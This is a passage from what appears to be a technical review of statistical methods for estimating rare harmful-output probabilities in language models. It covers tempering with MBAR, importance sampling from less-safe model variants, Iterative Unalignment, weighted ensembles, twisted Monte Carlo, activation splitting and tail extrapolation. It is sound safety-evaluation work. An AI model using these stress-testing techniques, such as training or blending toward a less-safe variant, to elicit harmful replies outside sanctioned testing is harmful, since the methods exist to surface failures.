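With two distributions and N samples from each, MBAR is the same as the optimal bridge. Write r for Z₂/Z₁ and l for exp(−(β₂ − β₁)f(x)). The equation for Z₂ becomes

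(1/N) Σ l/(l + r) = 1,

with the sum over both sets. For samples from the second set, l/(l + r) equals 1 − r/(l + r). Moving those terms to the other side gives

r = (average of l/(l + r) over P₁) / (average of 1/(l + r) over P₂),

which is the value that Meng and Wong's iteration reaches.

Pooling improves the estimate only modestly if the steps are already short. For the full four-outcome run with six steps, multiplying geometric bridges gave a relative variance of 2.30/N. Applying MBAR to the same seven sets of samples would reduce this to about 1.99/N. With 1,000 samples per distribution, the standard error would fall from 4.8% to 4.5%. MBAR needs no new model calls, so it is a reasonable default for any tempered run whose scores the tester has stored.

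MBAR also needs overlap between the distributions at different tilts. Dorman and colleagues check this with a matrix whose entries give the probability that a sample drawn at one tilt would be attributed to another. They require entries of at least 0.03 between neighbouring tilts, a cutoff from the chemistry literature. If the matrix splits into separate blocks, the data don't connect the tail to the base distribution.

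### The TinyStories experiment

Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories. The prompt was "Once upon a time, in a big forest, there lived a rhinoc". They measured the readability index of the whole text and the log-probability of the reply. Difficult text counts as a mild failure for a model that should write for children.

Tilting by log-probability raises the probability of the whole reply to a power. For example, a tilt of −1 squares this probability, which favours likely replies. Lowering the decoding temperature instead adjusts each token separately.

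For each quantity, they used ten tilts toward high values and ten toward low ones. Ten chains ran in each direction, and each made 40,000 moves at one tilt before going on to the next. Instead of setting the tilts adaptively, they used the rule of thumb that tilts up to about 10⁻ᵐ in size work well when extreme scores are around 10ᵐ. The rule that limits each step by its ratio of masses could replace this guess, since it needs only stored scores.

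The runs produced eight million proposals per quantity. Each proposal regrows 50 tokens on average, so this took about 400 million tokens, plus 200,000 plain replies. The comparison sample of about 4.2 million plain replies used roughly the same total number of tokens. Dorman and colleagues estimate that Google's production models process as many tokens as the whole study in about a second. For an outside tester, the waiting time may be the larger obstacle, because each chain made 400,000 moves in sequence, which would take 4.6 days at one second per move.

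The readability index was capped at 15 because extreme texts were making the chains reject nearly every proposal. The cap also turns the tilt into tempering. If f is minus the capped index, it cannot fall below −15, so exp(−βf) is a constant times exp(−βe), where e is the excess score for a threshold of −15. Texts that score 15 or more therefore keep their original proportions relative to one another.

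Many of the most difficult texts were gibberish. One reply introduces a friend named "Trurururu" and repeats "ru" dozens of times. The formula scores this as difficult because adding one 100-letter word to a text of 50 four-letter words raises the index by about nine points. The model gives such repetition a high probability, so these may be the most common difficult texts it writes. But the chains often got stuck in repetitive text, so its share of the samples is not a reliable estimate of how often the model writes it.

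### How far to trust the claimed gain

According to the slides, the method estimates probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about 10⁶ samples, a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. The published paper refers only to probabilities "orders of magnitude" smaller. The 10⁸ figure appears to come from dividing the 10¹⁴ plain replies needed to expect one such event by 10⁶. Dividing instead by 4.2 million, the number of plain replies that matches the experiment's token budget, gives about 2.4 × 10⁷.

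Both ratios depend on the assumption that the tail estimate is about as accurate as a plain estimate based on one expected event, which has a relative standard error of 100%. The paper's error analysis supports this only loosely. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of moves, some tail estimates changed by nearly as much as their value. They conclude that the results are probably of the right order of magnitude and that running longer chains would help more than running more of them.

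The 96% confidence intervals come from bootstrapping, with whole chains resampled with replacement and the calculation repeated 100 times. Resampling whole chains is sensible because successive texts in a chain resemble each other. But with ten chains in each direction, the interval cannot reflect a group of failures that none of the ten reached.

They also discarded any tilt whose Gelman–Rubin statistic was 1.1 or higher. This statistic compares the variance of the chains' average scores with the variance of scores within each chain, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. The limit is lenient, because a chain can pass when its 36,000 retained texts carry only as much information about the average score as ten independent texts. For long chains, a value of 1.1 means that the variance of the averages is a tenth of the variance within a chain, as it would be if each average were taken over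 ten independent draws.

An estimate of 10⁻¹⁴ is too small to check by plain sampling, but Yang and colleagues found events whose probabilities can be computed by other means. In their main test, the rare event is that a given token v appears anywhere in the reply. For each ordinary reply, they add up the model's probability of writing v at each position, stopping once v has appeared. The average of this sum is exactly the probability that v appears, because it adds the probabilities of a first appearance at each position. Even replies without v contribute to the average. On GPT-2 Small, an older model with about 120 million parameters, this gave reference values down to 10⁻⁹, with a relative standard error of 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event.

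Yang and colleagues then ran Dorman and colleagues' method on such events. It was accurate for moderately frequent events but recorded no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the method's local moves, which rarely find isolated groups of replies. This is the best outside evidence on the method, and it is unfavourable. However, Yang and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, which trains a new proposal model.

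The test also used a small budget, 1.38 times the full computation of the testers' own method. By their efficiency figures, this was equivalent to roughly 60,000 to 130,000 plain replies, depending on reply length. Dorman and colleagues used about four million replies' worth of tokens for each quantity. The test shows that with the smaller budget the method reached little further than plain sampling, which would also be expected to produce about one hit at a probability of 10⁻⁵. It does not show that the method fails at its original scale.

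### What a learned judge would change

Dorman and colleagues compute one score with a formula and the other from the model's own probabilities. Neither uses a learned judge, so both are fast to compute, exact and the same each time. They list a safety measure on a larger model as future work.

A judge would have to score every proposal. Tilting in one direction took four million proposals, which would take 4.6 days of processor time at 0.1 seconds per verdict, and far longer if the judge reasons before it answers. In theory, the adaptive method needs far fewer verdicts. With 1,000 replies, 11 steps and eight moves per step, it requires 89,000 judge calls and generates as much text as 45,000 full replies. But it is doubtful that eight regrowth moves can separate copied replies, because the openings change so slowly.

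As in tempering, a yes-or-no judge would not guide the chain toward failures. Dorman and colleagues recommend tilting by a graded proxy, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text, and using the judge's verdict only in the final estimate. This is valid because the MBAR weights apply to any event, and the judge can score a sample of the stored texts afterwards. But the proxy has to rise for most kinds of failure. Dangerous replies that use none of the listed words are rare in the samples and can carry very large weights, the same problem that arises when a new judge is applied after a tempered run.

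Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, do tilt by a learned reward model. Their purpose is training. They look for low-reward replies in order to make the model less likely to write them, and they do not estimate normalising constants. With r for the reward, they consider two targets:

P0(x) exp(−βr(x)), and P0(x) restricted to replies with r(x) < η.

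To sample from a target, Zhao and colleagues train a second language model to imitate it and use that model as the proposal for importance sampling, with the weights scaled to sum to 1. In limited tests, the thresholded target did worse than the soft one. They suspect this is because the soft target always pushes the second model toward lower reward, while the thresholded target gives it nothing to learn from when no sample falls below η. The adaptive β rule addresses the same difficulty by approaching the threshold in steps.

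In a toy experiment, the model wrote two-token replies to "This man is a", and the reward was the logit of a toxicity classifier. Because the replies were so short, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of those containing listed bad words. Their method kept reducing this probability after standard reinforcement learning had almost stopped, at nearly the same average reward. A soft tilt by a learned classifier can therefore supply useful examples of rare bad replies, but the experiment did not test whether it gives accurate probabilities.

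The thresholded target is useful for measurement because its normalising constant is p, whereas the soft target's constant can depend mostly on a few extreme replies. Suppose ordinary failures have a reward of 0 and a total probability of 10⁻⁶, while one bizarre reply has a reward of −10 and a probability of 10⁻⁹. At β = 1, the bizarre reply gets 22 times as much weight as all the ordinary failures together. That may suit training, where the aim is to find the worst replies, but most of an estimator's samples would be of a reply that makes up about a thousandth of the failure probability. Capping the reward at the threshold, as Dorman and colleagues in effect did with the readability index, keeps the gradual approach to failures and preserves their relative probabilities.

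## Other ways to estimate rare language-model failures

The chains in the TinyStories experiment moved slowly because most moves rewrote only the end of a reply. A tester can avoid such chains by drawing replies from a less safe model and reweighting them, by copying promising half-written replies, or by measuring a failure where it is common and extrapolating to where it is rare. Rare inputs require different methods.

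### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, with a less safe version of the model under test as the proposal. With N answers from this proposal, Q, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ h(xᵢ) P0(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge flags answer x and 0 otherwise. If Q writes a certain harmful answer with probability 0.02 and the original writes it with probability 10⁻⁶, each copy has a weight of 0.00005.

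The estimate is unbiased as long as Q can write every harmful answer that the original can. Its precision depends on two quantities, which Yang and colleagues separate in a formula for the relative variance:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of Q's answers that fail, and χ² measures how far the mix of failures under Q differs from the mix under P0. If failures come in a few kinds, χ² is the sum of (share under P0)²/(share under Q) over the kinds, minus 1. Plain sampling has r = p and χ² = 0, which gives (1 − p)/(pN) as before. A less safe proposal raises r but can also raise χ².

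Suppose failures come in two kinds that are equally common under P0. Half of Q's answers fail, but only one in a thousand of those failures is the second kind. Then χ² is about 249, and 500 samples give a relative standard error of 100%. A tester would rarely notice the problem, because in 78% of runs the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true value, with a reported error of 4.5%. In most of the other runs, a single answer of the second kind raises the estimate to about 2.5 times the true value.

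Long answers make this worse, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently and normally with standard deviation σ, then 1 + χ² is exp(Lσ²) for an answer of L tokens. For 200 tokens, 1 + χ² is about 7 at σ = 0.1 and about 3,000 at σ = 0.2. Angell and colleagues propose extending the method to models that reason before they answer. For a reasoning chain of 5,000 tokens, 1 + χ² would be about 270,000 at σ = 0.05.

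They keep Q close to the original model in two ways. In the first, Q generates only the opening and the original model generates the rest. The ratio is 1 for every token after the switch, so with σ = 0.2 and a switch after 20 tokens, the factor of 3,000 falls to about 2. The second mixes the two models' probabilities at each token. If the original model's share of the mixture is a, no token's ratio can exceed 1/a, but the product over a long answer can still be very large. Drawing a fraction a of whole answers from the original model instead, and using the combined distribution in the weights, would limit each answer's weight to 1/a and the variance to 1/a times that of plain sampling.

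Angell and colleagues choose the settings with the cross-entropy method, which fits a proposal to weighted examples of the rare event. They draw answers under randomly chosen settings, reweight the flagged ones to match P0, and pick the setting that makes those answers most likely on average. They did this on a tenth of the 313 StrongREJECT requests and used the chosen proposal for every request.

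### How well the less safe proposal worked

The main test covered five safety-trained models and used the StrongREJECT judge. For each request, Angell and colleagues compared an estimate from 1,000 proposal answers with one from 10,000 plain answers, and most pairs agreed closely. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates around 10⁻⁴.

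The reference values are too imprecise to confirm the second claim. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 answers contain one failure on average, so the reference has a relative standard error of about 100%. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference sample had no failures. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ would produce a failure in about one reference sample in ten, and in those samples the reference rate would be at least ten times too high. The evidence is stronger at 10⁻³, where the reference contains about ten failures, but ten failures are compatible with any rate from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³.

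Many of the published estimates are far below this range. For the request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method gave 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Such a low estimate may mean that the model is very safe, or that Q wrote harmful answers the original model would almost never write and missed the ones it would. The higher estimates have some independent support, because plain sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimated rates produced harmful answers sooner.

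In a second test, a general language model judged sycophancy and hallucination on 20 leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

This approach is better than tempering when the tester has the model's weights, the answers are short, and many prompts can share one proposal. The samples are independent, so they can all be drawn in parallel and no chain can get stuck. A yes-or-no judge is enough for the estimate, but the tester needs some failures to choose the proposal.

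### Training a proposal for rarer events

Iterative Unalignment, a method from Yang and colleagues, uses a more flexible proposal. It trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, while a penalty limits how far the copy departs from the original. Training needs no examples of the event, which helps when the event is too rare to collect any.

Instead of examples, the tester supplies a graded signal to guide the search. The signal does not have to define the event. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data. This event requires a delete command, so a signal for the command alone could guide the search, and an exact check would later discard the cases without the permissions. A signal that is too broad wastes samples, but missing some kinds of failure is worse because the proposal may then almost never produce them,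 as in the example with two kinds of failure.

The algorithm strengthens or relaxes the penalty according to the effective sample size of the weights. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the observed weights whether the proposal covers failures that have not appeared. Q rarely generates the failures that add most to χ², so a typical batch contains none of them and χ² looks small.

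The tests covered more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. The main events only require a given token to appear in the reply, so no learned judge was needed for them. For events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training.

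The individual estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average across events. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ could therefore get an estimate anywhere from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that range corresponds to between about two and 400 failures a day. More samples should narrow the range if the proposal covers all the important failures.

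Iterative Unalignment has the best-verified results for outputs with very low probabilities. It is the strongest candidate when a tester can train a copy of the model and expects failures to fall into separate groups that a chain would not move between. But the events used to verify it are much simpler than harmful advice, and nobody has yet shown the same gains with a learned safety judge.

### Benchmarks that a model almost always passes

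The cross-entropy method can also change the mix of test questions if a program generates them from adjustable parameters. The tester runs a first batch, moves the parameters toward the questions with the worst scores, and repeats. The final batch contains many failures, and the tester weights its results to match the original mix of questions.

For example, suppose 1% of the questions in an arithmetic benchmark have very long numbers. The model fails 5% of these and none of the others, so p is 0.0005. If half the questions in the final batch have long numbers, each of those has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The relative variance falls from 1,999/N to 39/N, so the tester needs only about 1/51 as many questions for the same precision. Every batch should still include a few draws from the original mix, in case the model also fails on questions that the shifted parameters rarely produce.

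With few parameters and independent questions, this method is simpler than tempering. The judge is usually an answer key, and its mistakes matter as much as a learned judge's. If the key is wrong on one question in a thousand, even a perfect model would appear to fail twice as often as the model in this example actually does.

### Copying promising openings

Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method draws every token from the original model and changes only how many continuations each unfinished reply gets. It starts N replies with a weight of 1/N each and pauses them at set checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it sorts the unfinished replies into bins, aiming to group those with similar chances of failure. It then draws about the same number of copies from every occupied bin and divides each bin's total weight equally among its copies.

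Suppose 1,000 stories have a weight of 0.001 each. At the first checkpoint, 990 look harmless and 10 look suspicious, and the algorithm keeps 500 copies from each bin. The suspicious bin has a total weight of 0.01, so each of its copies gets 0.00002, while each harmless copy gets 0.00198. If four suspicious stories and no harmless ones turn out toxic, the estimate is 4 × 0.00002 = 0.00008.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins. A reply with weight w in a bin of total weight W gets, on average, nw/W of the bin's n copies. Each copy has weight W/n, so the copies together have an average weight of w, the same as the original. A poor choice of bins therefore affects only the variance, which for large N is σ²/N with

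σ² = Σ (π²/α) U + Σ (π²/α) V.

The sums run over checkpoints and bins. π is the probability that a plain reply falls in the bin, and α is the share of the N replies that the algorithm assigns to the bin. U measures how much the chance of eventual failure changes, on average, as the model writes the next stretch of text. V measures how much that chance differs among openings in the same bin. The start counts as a checkpoint with a single bin, where π and α are 1 and V is 0.

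Suppose there is a single later checkpoint, and 1% of openings have a 1% chance of ending in failure while the rest have none, so p is 10⁻⁴. If the bins separate the two groups perfectly and each gets half the replies, the formula gives a σ² of about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. For plain sampling, σ² is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 34 times as large. If the openings are instead split into two equal bins that are unrelated to the risk, σ² is 1% higher than for plain sampling.

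### What copying gained in practice

Liu and colleagues measured far smaller gains than those in this example. For one story prompt, the toxic-story rate was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ in about a million plain samples, according to a learned toxicity classifier. They ran each method 40 times with 14,336 samples per run. Plain sampling with this budget would have a standard deviation of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, which the table compares with the measured spread of each method. Liu and colleagues report the gains for weighted ensemble, and the same calculation gives the gains for the other two methods.

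| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation of one run | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, internal representations and then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 |
| Less safe proposal | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.62 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 |

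The best version groups openings by the model's internal representations at first, then by the judge's score once there is enough text to judge. It beat plain sampling, but Liu and colleagues tried many representations, so the best result probably overstates how well the method works. By this measure, the two methods that learn a proposal did worse than plain sampling. They seldom returned an estimate of zero, which plain sampling would return in 84% of runs. Much of the spread in their estimates comes from occasional large overestimates.

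Liu and colleagues rank the methods mainly by how far the mean estimate is from the reference, a distance that ranges from 1% to 73%. That ranking is weak evidence because both quantities are uncertain. The mean of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25% even for the best version, and the reference, with about 13 failures, has a standard error of 28%.

They also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using the StrongREJECT judge, 1,024 samples and five runs. The failure rates for three requests were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. For the first two, weighted ensemble had a spread of about 20%, compared with a theoretical 19% and 16% for plain sampling, so it was no improvement. For the third, its spread was 27%, compared with 62% for plain sampling. Both learned proposals fell well short of the reference on the two more common failures.

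Weighted ensemble can be worth using even when the gain is modest, because it needs no training and its samples remain valid if the definition of failure changes. It suits testers who would otherwise use plain sampling and who can read the model's internal representations. On a closed model, testers have to define the bins using only the score, which made the method less efficient than plain sampling in the story test.

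### Twists and adaptive levels

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo also works on partial replies, but it uses a learned function to choose which ones to copy. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls this function a twist, ψₜ. It rates the first t tokens of a reply by how well the reply is likely to end. The sampler aims to draw partial replies with probability proportional to P0(x₁:ₜ) ψₜ(x₁:ₜ). If the model's next token raises a partial reply's rating from 0.001 to 0.01, the sampler multiplies that reply's weight by ten before it next makes copies.

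For rare failures, the ideal twist is the probability that the opening will end in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that computing it exactly means summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies. For an empty opening, the ideal twist is the failure probability p itself. In practice, a learned model has to approximate the ideal twist.

A poor approximation does not bias the estimate. Each intermediate rating raises an opening's weight at one step and lowers it by the same factor at the next, so the ratings cancel over the whole reply. *Foresight* (2026), which uses twists to study rare events in random processes, notes that any positive twist keeps the estimate unbiased. It also finds that calculating the probability directly with a trained classifier gives a result that has no error bar and is biased if the classifier is miscalibrated.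 Using the same classifier as a twist removes both problems.

Training the twist is harder for rare failures because the usual method needs examples of failing replies. Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng combined twists with adaptive levels in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026). Levels suit this problem because replies that pass a mild threshold can provide training examples before any reply reaches the strict one. The main comparisons with weighted ensemble include the 2024 version but not this one, so they do not show how much the levels help.

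Twists make sense when a tester will check the same prompt for the same failure many times, because every run can reuse the same training. Tempering needs no training, but its chains have to rewrite finished replies, whereas a twist can redirect a reply while the model is still writing it.

### When the input is the rare part

Wu and Hilton studied rare cases in which a random input makes the model choose a particular token. A program can check exactly whether this happens, so they didn't need a judge.

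Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that give the target token a high score, then reweight those inputs to match the original distribution. One method uses MCMC to sample inputs with a preference that grows exponentially with score, much like tilting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest tokens these searches often find no input that produces the token, so the estimated probability is zero.

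Wu and Hilton also proposed quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which cannot fail in this way. It works on activations, the lists of numbers inside the network from which the model computes its token scores. QLD splits each recorded activation into a part that points toward the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 10,000 inputs into 100 million artificial activations, and QLD counts how many of them would make the model output the target token.

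This assumes that the two parts are independent. QLD first rescales the activations so that the parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a strong first part occurs only with a remainder that favours another token, QLD will count combinations that no real input produces. Parulekar and Liu find that the errors are mainly overestimates.

Their alternative, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), runs splitting on the activations. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the recorded activations, draws samples from it, and uses the target token's score to set the levels. Langevin moves separate the copies at each level. The gradient in these moves comes from the fitted distribution and keeps the samples near typical activations, while the levels push them toward the target.

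Splitting then estimates the probability under the fitted distribution, so any error in the fit biases the estimate, and more sampling cannot reduce that bias. In the toy case with failure at x ≤ −4, a fitted normal distribution whose standard deviation is 5% too large gives an estimate 2.2 times too high. With failure at x ≤ −6, the estimate is 5.6 times too high. The fit is least certain in the tail, where few recorded activations are available to check it.

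Parulekar and Liu tested transformers with one, two and four layers, on tokens with probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. QLD could do better under a loss that penalises underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

Activation methods are attractive when the failure is a single token choice, the tester can read the activations, and searches over text find no failures. They do not extend easily to whole replies, because each new token changes the activations that follow. For a closed model given random prompts, Eshra and colleagues use subset simulation on the prompts, which needs only the model's replies and a graded score.

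### Extrapolating from failures that are common

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, use a less safe variant of a model without reweighting its answers. They blend the two models' logits at every token,

α × (original logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe logits),

so that α = 1 is the original model. They measure how often the blended model complies with a harmful request at several values of α, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate where it is below 50%, and extend the line to α = 1.

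For example, suppose the blended model complies 30 times in 100 at α = 0.6 and 3 times in 100 at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for each step of 0.1, so extending the line gives 3 × 10⁻⁵ at α = 1. If the second count had been 5, the prediction would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly eight times higher. The published method uses steps of 0.05 and often has more points, which makes it less sensitive to any one count. But with 100 answers per point, it cannot measure rates much below 1%, so it has to extrapolate the rest of the line.

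Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. They took requests that had produced no compliant answer in 100 tries and tried to identify which would produce at least one in 100,000 tries. Their method distinguished these requests from the rest as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than importance sampling from the less safe variant did.

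The test measures ranking, so making every estimate a thousand times too low would not change the score. The importance-sampling baseline was also simpler than Angell and colleagues' version, since it used the less safe model for the whole answer without optimising the proposal. The result is good evidence that extrapolation can pick out the requests that most need further testing, but weaker evidence for the failure rates themselves, because nothing guarantees that the line stays straight.

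A tester with both sets of logits could avoid relying on the line. Every blended model gives exact token probabilities, so the tester can pool the answers from all values of α. Weighting each answer by P0(x)/Σₖ NₖPₖ(x), where Nₖ is the number of answers from blend k, gives an unbiased estimate. This is the MBAR formula without unknown constants. The weights would still vary widely for long answers. Pernice and Aranguri did not test this combination.

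In 2025, Jones and colleagues instead extrapolated across prompts. They estimated a failure probability for each of many prompts, fitted the upper tail of those probabilities, and used the fit to predict the highest failure probability in a much larger set. For example, if the highest failure probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁵ among 10,000, it will be about 10⁻⁴ among a million if the trend continues. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues found that repeated sampling took too much computation, so they used the probability of one fixed harmful reply as a stand-in. This removes the need for a judge but ignores other ways of failing.

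Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-in with their importance-sampling estimates. If a share F of prompts has a failure rate at or below τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 0.999 and 1,000 prompts, that chance is 63%. They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, and the estimate predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. However, the set contains 25 versions of each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request on both sides. The test is therefore better evidence for forecasts about new wordings than about new subjects.

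Unlike a tempered run on one prompt, tail extrapolation estimates the failure rate of the worst prompt in a large deployment. It still needs failure rates for individual prompts, which tempering can supply.

### Choosing among the methods

The table's last column gives the smallest probability at which someone compared the method's estimate with a reference value. That probability is often much larger than the method's smallest published estimate.

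| Method | Access needed | Bias | Extra training | Reuse when the judge changes | Smallest probability tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less safe proposal | Weights | None in theory; often too low if Q misses failures | No training, but a search over settings | Valid, but imprecise for failures Q seldom writes | About 10⁻⁵, with a rough reference |
| Iterative Unalignment | Weights | None in theory; same risk | Yes, for each event | Same as above | About 10⁻⁹ |
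| Cross-entropy on generated questions | Question generator and model's answers | None in theory; same risk | Fitting a few parameters | Same as above | – |
| Weighted ensemble | Continuation of partial replies; internal representations for the best results | None | No | Yes | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token-by-token control of sampling | None in theory; often too low in tests | Yes, for the twist | Valid, but imprecise for failures the twist rates low | About 10⁻⁵ |
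| Input search | Weights, and exact input probabilities | None in theory; often zero for the rarest events | No | New search for each token | About 10⁻⁹ |
| QLD | Activations | Usually too high | No | Recorded activations can serve for another token | About 10⁻⁹ |
| GA-AMLS | Activations | Depends on the fitted distribution | Fitting the distribution | The fit can serve for another token, with a new splitting run | About 10⁻⁹ |
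| Blending and extrapolating | Logits of the model and a less safe variant | Unknown, depends on the straight line | No, if a variant exists | Yes, by judging stored answers again | About 10⁻⁵, ranking only |
| Extrapolating across prompts | A failure rate for each prompt | Depends on the fitted tail | No | New rates for every prompt | Depends on the method that supplies the rates |

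## Checking an estimate before relying on it

Several of those methods are unbiased in theory but often underestimate the failure probability, usually because of a missed failure region, a group of failures that no sample reached. This is the most dangerous error in rare-event estimation because it makes the system look safer than it is, and nothing in the run looks wrong.

Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶, with 80% of it in one region and 20% in another. If all of a run's samples end up in the smaller region, the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁷, a fifth of the true value. If the samples cover that region well, the estimated relative standard error may be 10%, which gives a 95% interval from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. A run with more samples that still misses the larger region would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower interval.

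### How a run loses the main region

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) gives an example that can be worked out exactly. Two coordinates are standard normal, and a case fails if the first is at least 4 or the second is at least 5. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and 99% of it comes from the first coordinate. However, the score falls quickly as the second coordinate rises toward 2, but barely changes with the first until that passes 3.5. Among cases that score 0.3 or less, only about one in 210 lies toward the main failure region, where the first coordinate is at least 4.

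Subset simulation keeps the cases with the lowest scores, so in a typical run all the samples drift toward the minor region. A run that loses the main region estimates only the minor region's probability, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 110 times too low. Kanjilal and Bect ran the method 10,000 times with 500 samples per level. Most estimates were far too low, and the root-mean-square error on a log scale corresponded to a factor of 78. The average of all 10,000 estimates was still almost exactly right, at 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, because a minority of runs gave estimates that were much too high. With 4,000 samples per level, the root-mean-square error still corresponded to a factor of 5.

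### When the usual signs of quality mislead

Repeated runs can give similar estimates and still miss a failure region. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, tested importance sampling on a two-dimensional problem with three failure regions. The region where both coordinates are negative is hard to find because the score first moves away from failure on the way there, then drops abruptly. Direct calculation shows that this region holds about 23% of the failure probability at the rarest setting they tested.

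At that setting, the average estimate from the standard method with three mixture components was 24% away from the reference value, which came from 10⁸ plain samples. The estimates varied by only 7% across 50 runs, so nearly all of them probably missed the same region. With six components, the average was 31% off. The safe version adds a heavy-tailed distribution to the proposal, so more samples land far from typical cases. Its estimates varied more, by 15%, but their average was only 8% off.

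Effective sample size can be just as misleading. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, studied neural networks trained to draw samples from an unnormalised density. One test sampler reproduced one region of the target exactly but missed the other seven, which held 87% of the probability. Its effective sample size was still 99% of the maximum because all its samples had nearly equal weights.

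Another possible check compares the sampler's normalising constant with a separate estimate of the true one. Xu proves that the sampler's constant is too small by exactly the share of probability in the missed regions, so the comparison works if the separate estimate is accurate. But with too few samples, the separate estimate tends to be too low as well, and the check then shows nothing missing. The comparison also cannot detect when samples reach every region but in the wrong proportions. In Xu's tests, it gave a missing probability of zero when as much as 64% of the probability was in the wrong place. Such errors matter in a tempered run because bridge sampling treats the samples as correct draws from each distribution.

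Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations can certify that a sampler has missed nothing. The checks below can therefore expose a bad estimate, but an estimate that passes them all may still be wrong.

### Plain sampling and repeated runs

The simplest check is to compare the method with plain sampling at a threshold loose enough for both to work. If the probability of failure at that threshold is about 10⁻³, then 100,000 plain draws contain about 100 failures and give a relative standard error of 10%. Reweighting the stored samples from the tempered run gives a second estimate for the same threshold. A clear disagreement between the two usually means a mistake in the setup, such as a reversed sign, different decoding settings in the two programs, or a tempering step that was too long.

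This comparison can miss a region that becomes important only in the far tail. In Kanjilal and Bect's example, about 2.3% of cases score 0.3 or less, and a run that had lost the main region would still estimate that proportion to within 0.5%. For scores of 0.2 or less (probability 1.4 × 10⁻³), its estimate would be 5% too low, an error that a sample of 100 failures cannot reveal. For scores of 0.1 or less (probability 8 × 10⁻⁵), it would be 60% too low. A tester should therefore compare at several thresholds, as far into the tail as the budget allows, and check whether the gap grows.

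The next check is to repeat the whole run, including the choice of β values and any training of flows, with new random seeds. The spread of the results reflects poor mixing and overfitted flows, which the error formula ignores. The spread reveals a missed region only if some runs find it. If each run has an 80% chance of missing a region, three runs will all miss it about half the time, and ten runs will all miss it about 11% of the time.

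A tester should average the estimates themselves, including any unusually high ones. In Kanjilal and Bect's example, the average was correct only because it included the high runs. Discarding them as flukes or taking the median would have given an answer far too low.

Repeating an estimate also cannot reveal an error that every run shares. Parulekar and Liu found that the error of their activation-splitting method, GA-AMLS, varied less between runs for the same token than between tokens. They traced some of its worst underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the activations.

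### Ancestors, acceptance rates and overlap

Every final sample descends from one of the N cases that began the run. A program can track this ancestry by numbering the starting cases and copying each number when it resamples. In a run with 1,000 samples and 11 hard levels that each pass 30%, about 47 of the starting cases should have descendants at the end if the moves mix well. If only three do, the final samples may contain little independent information.

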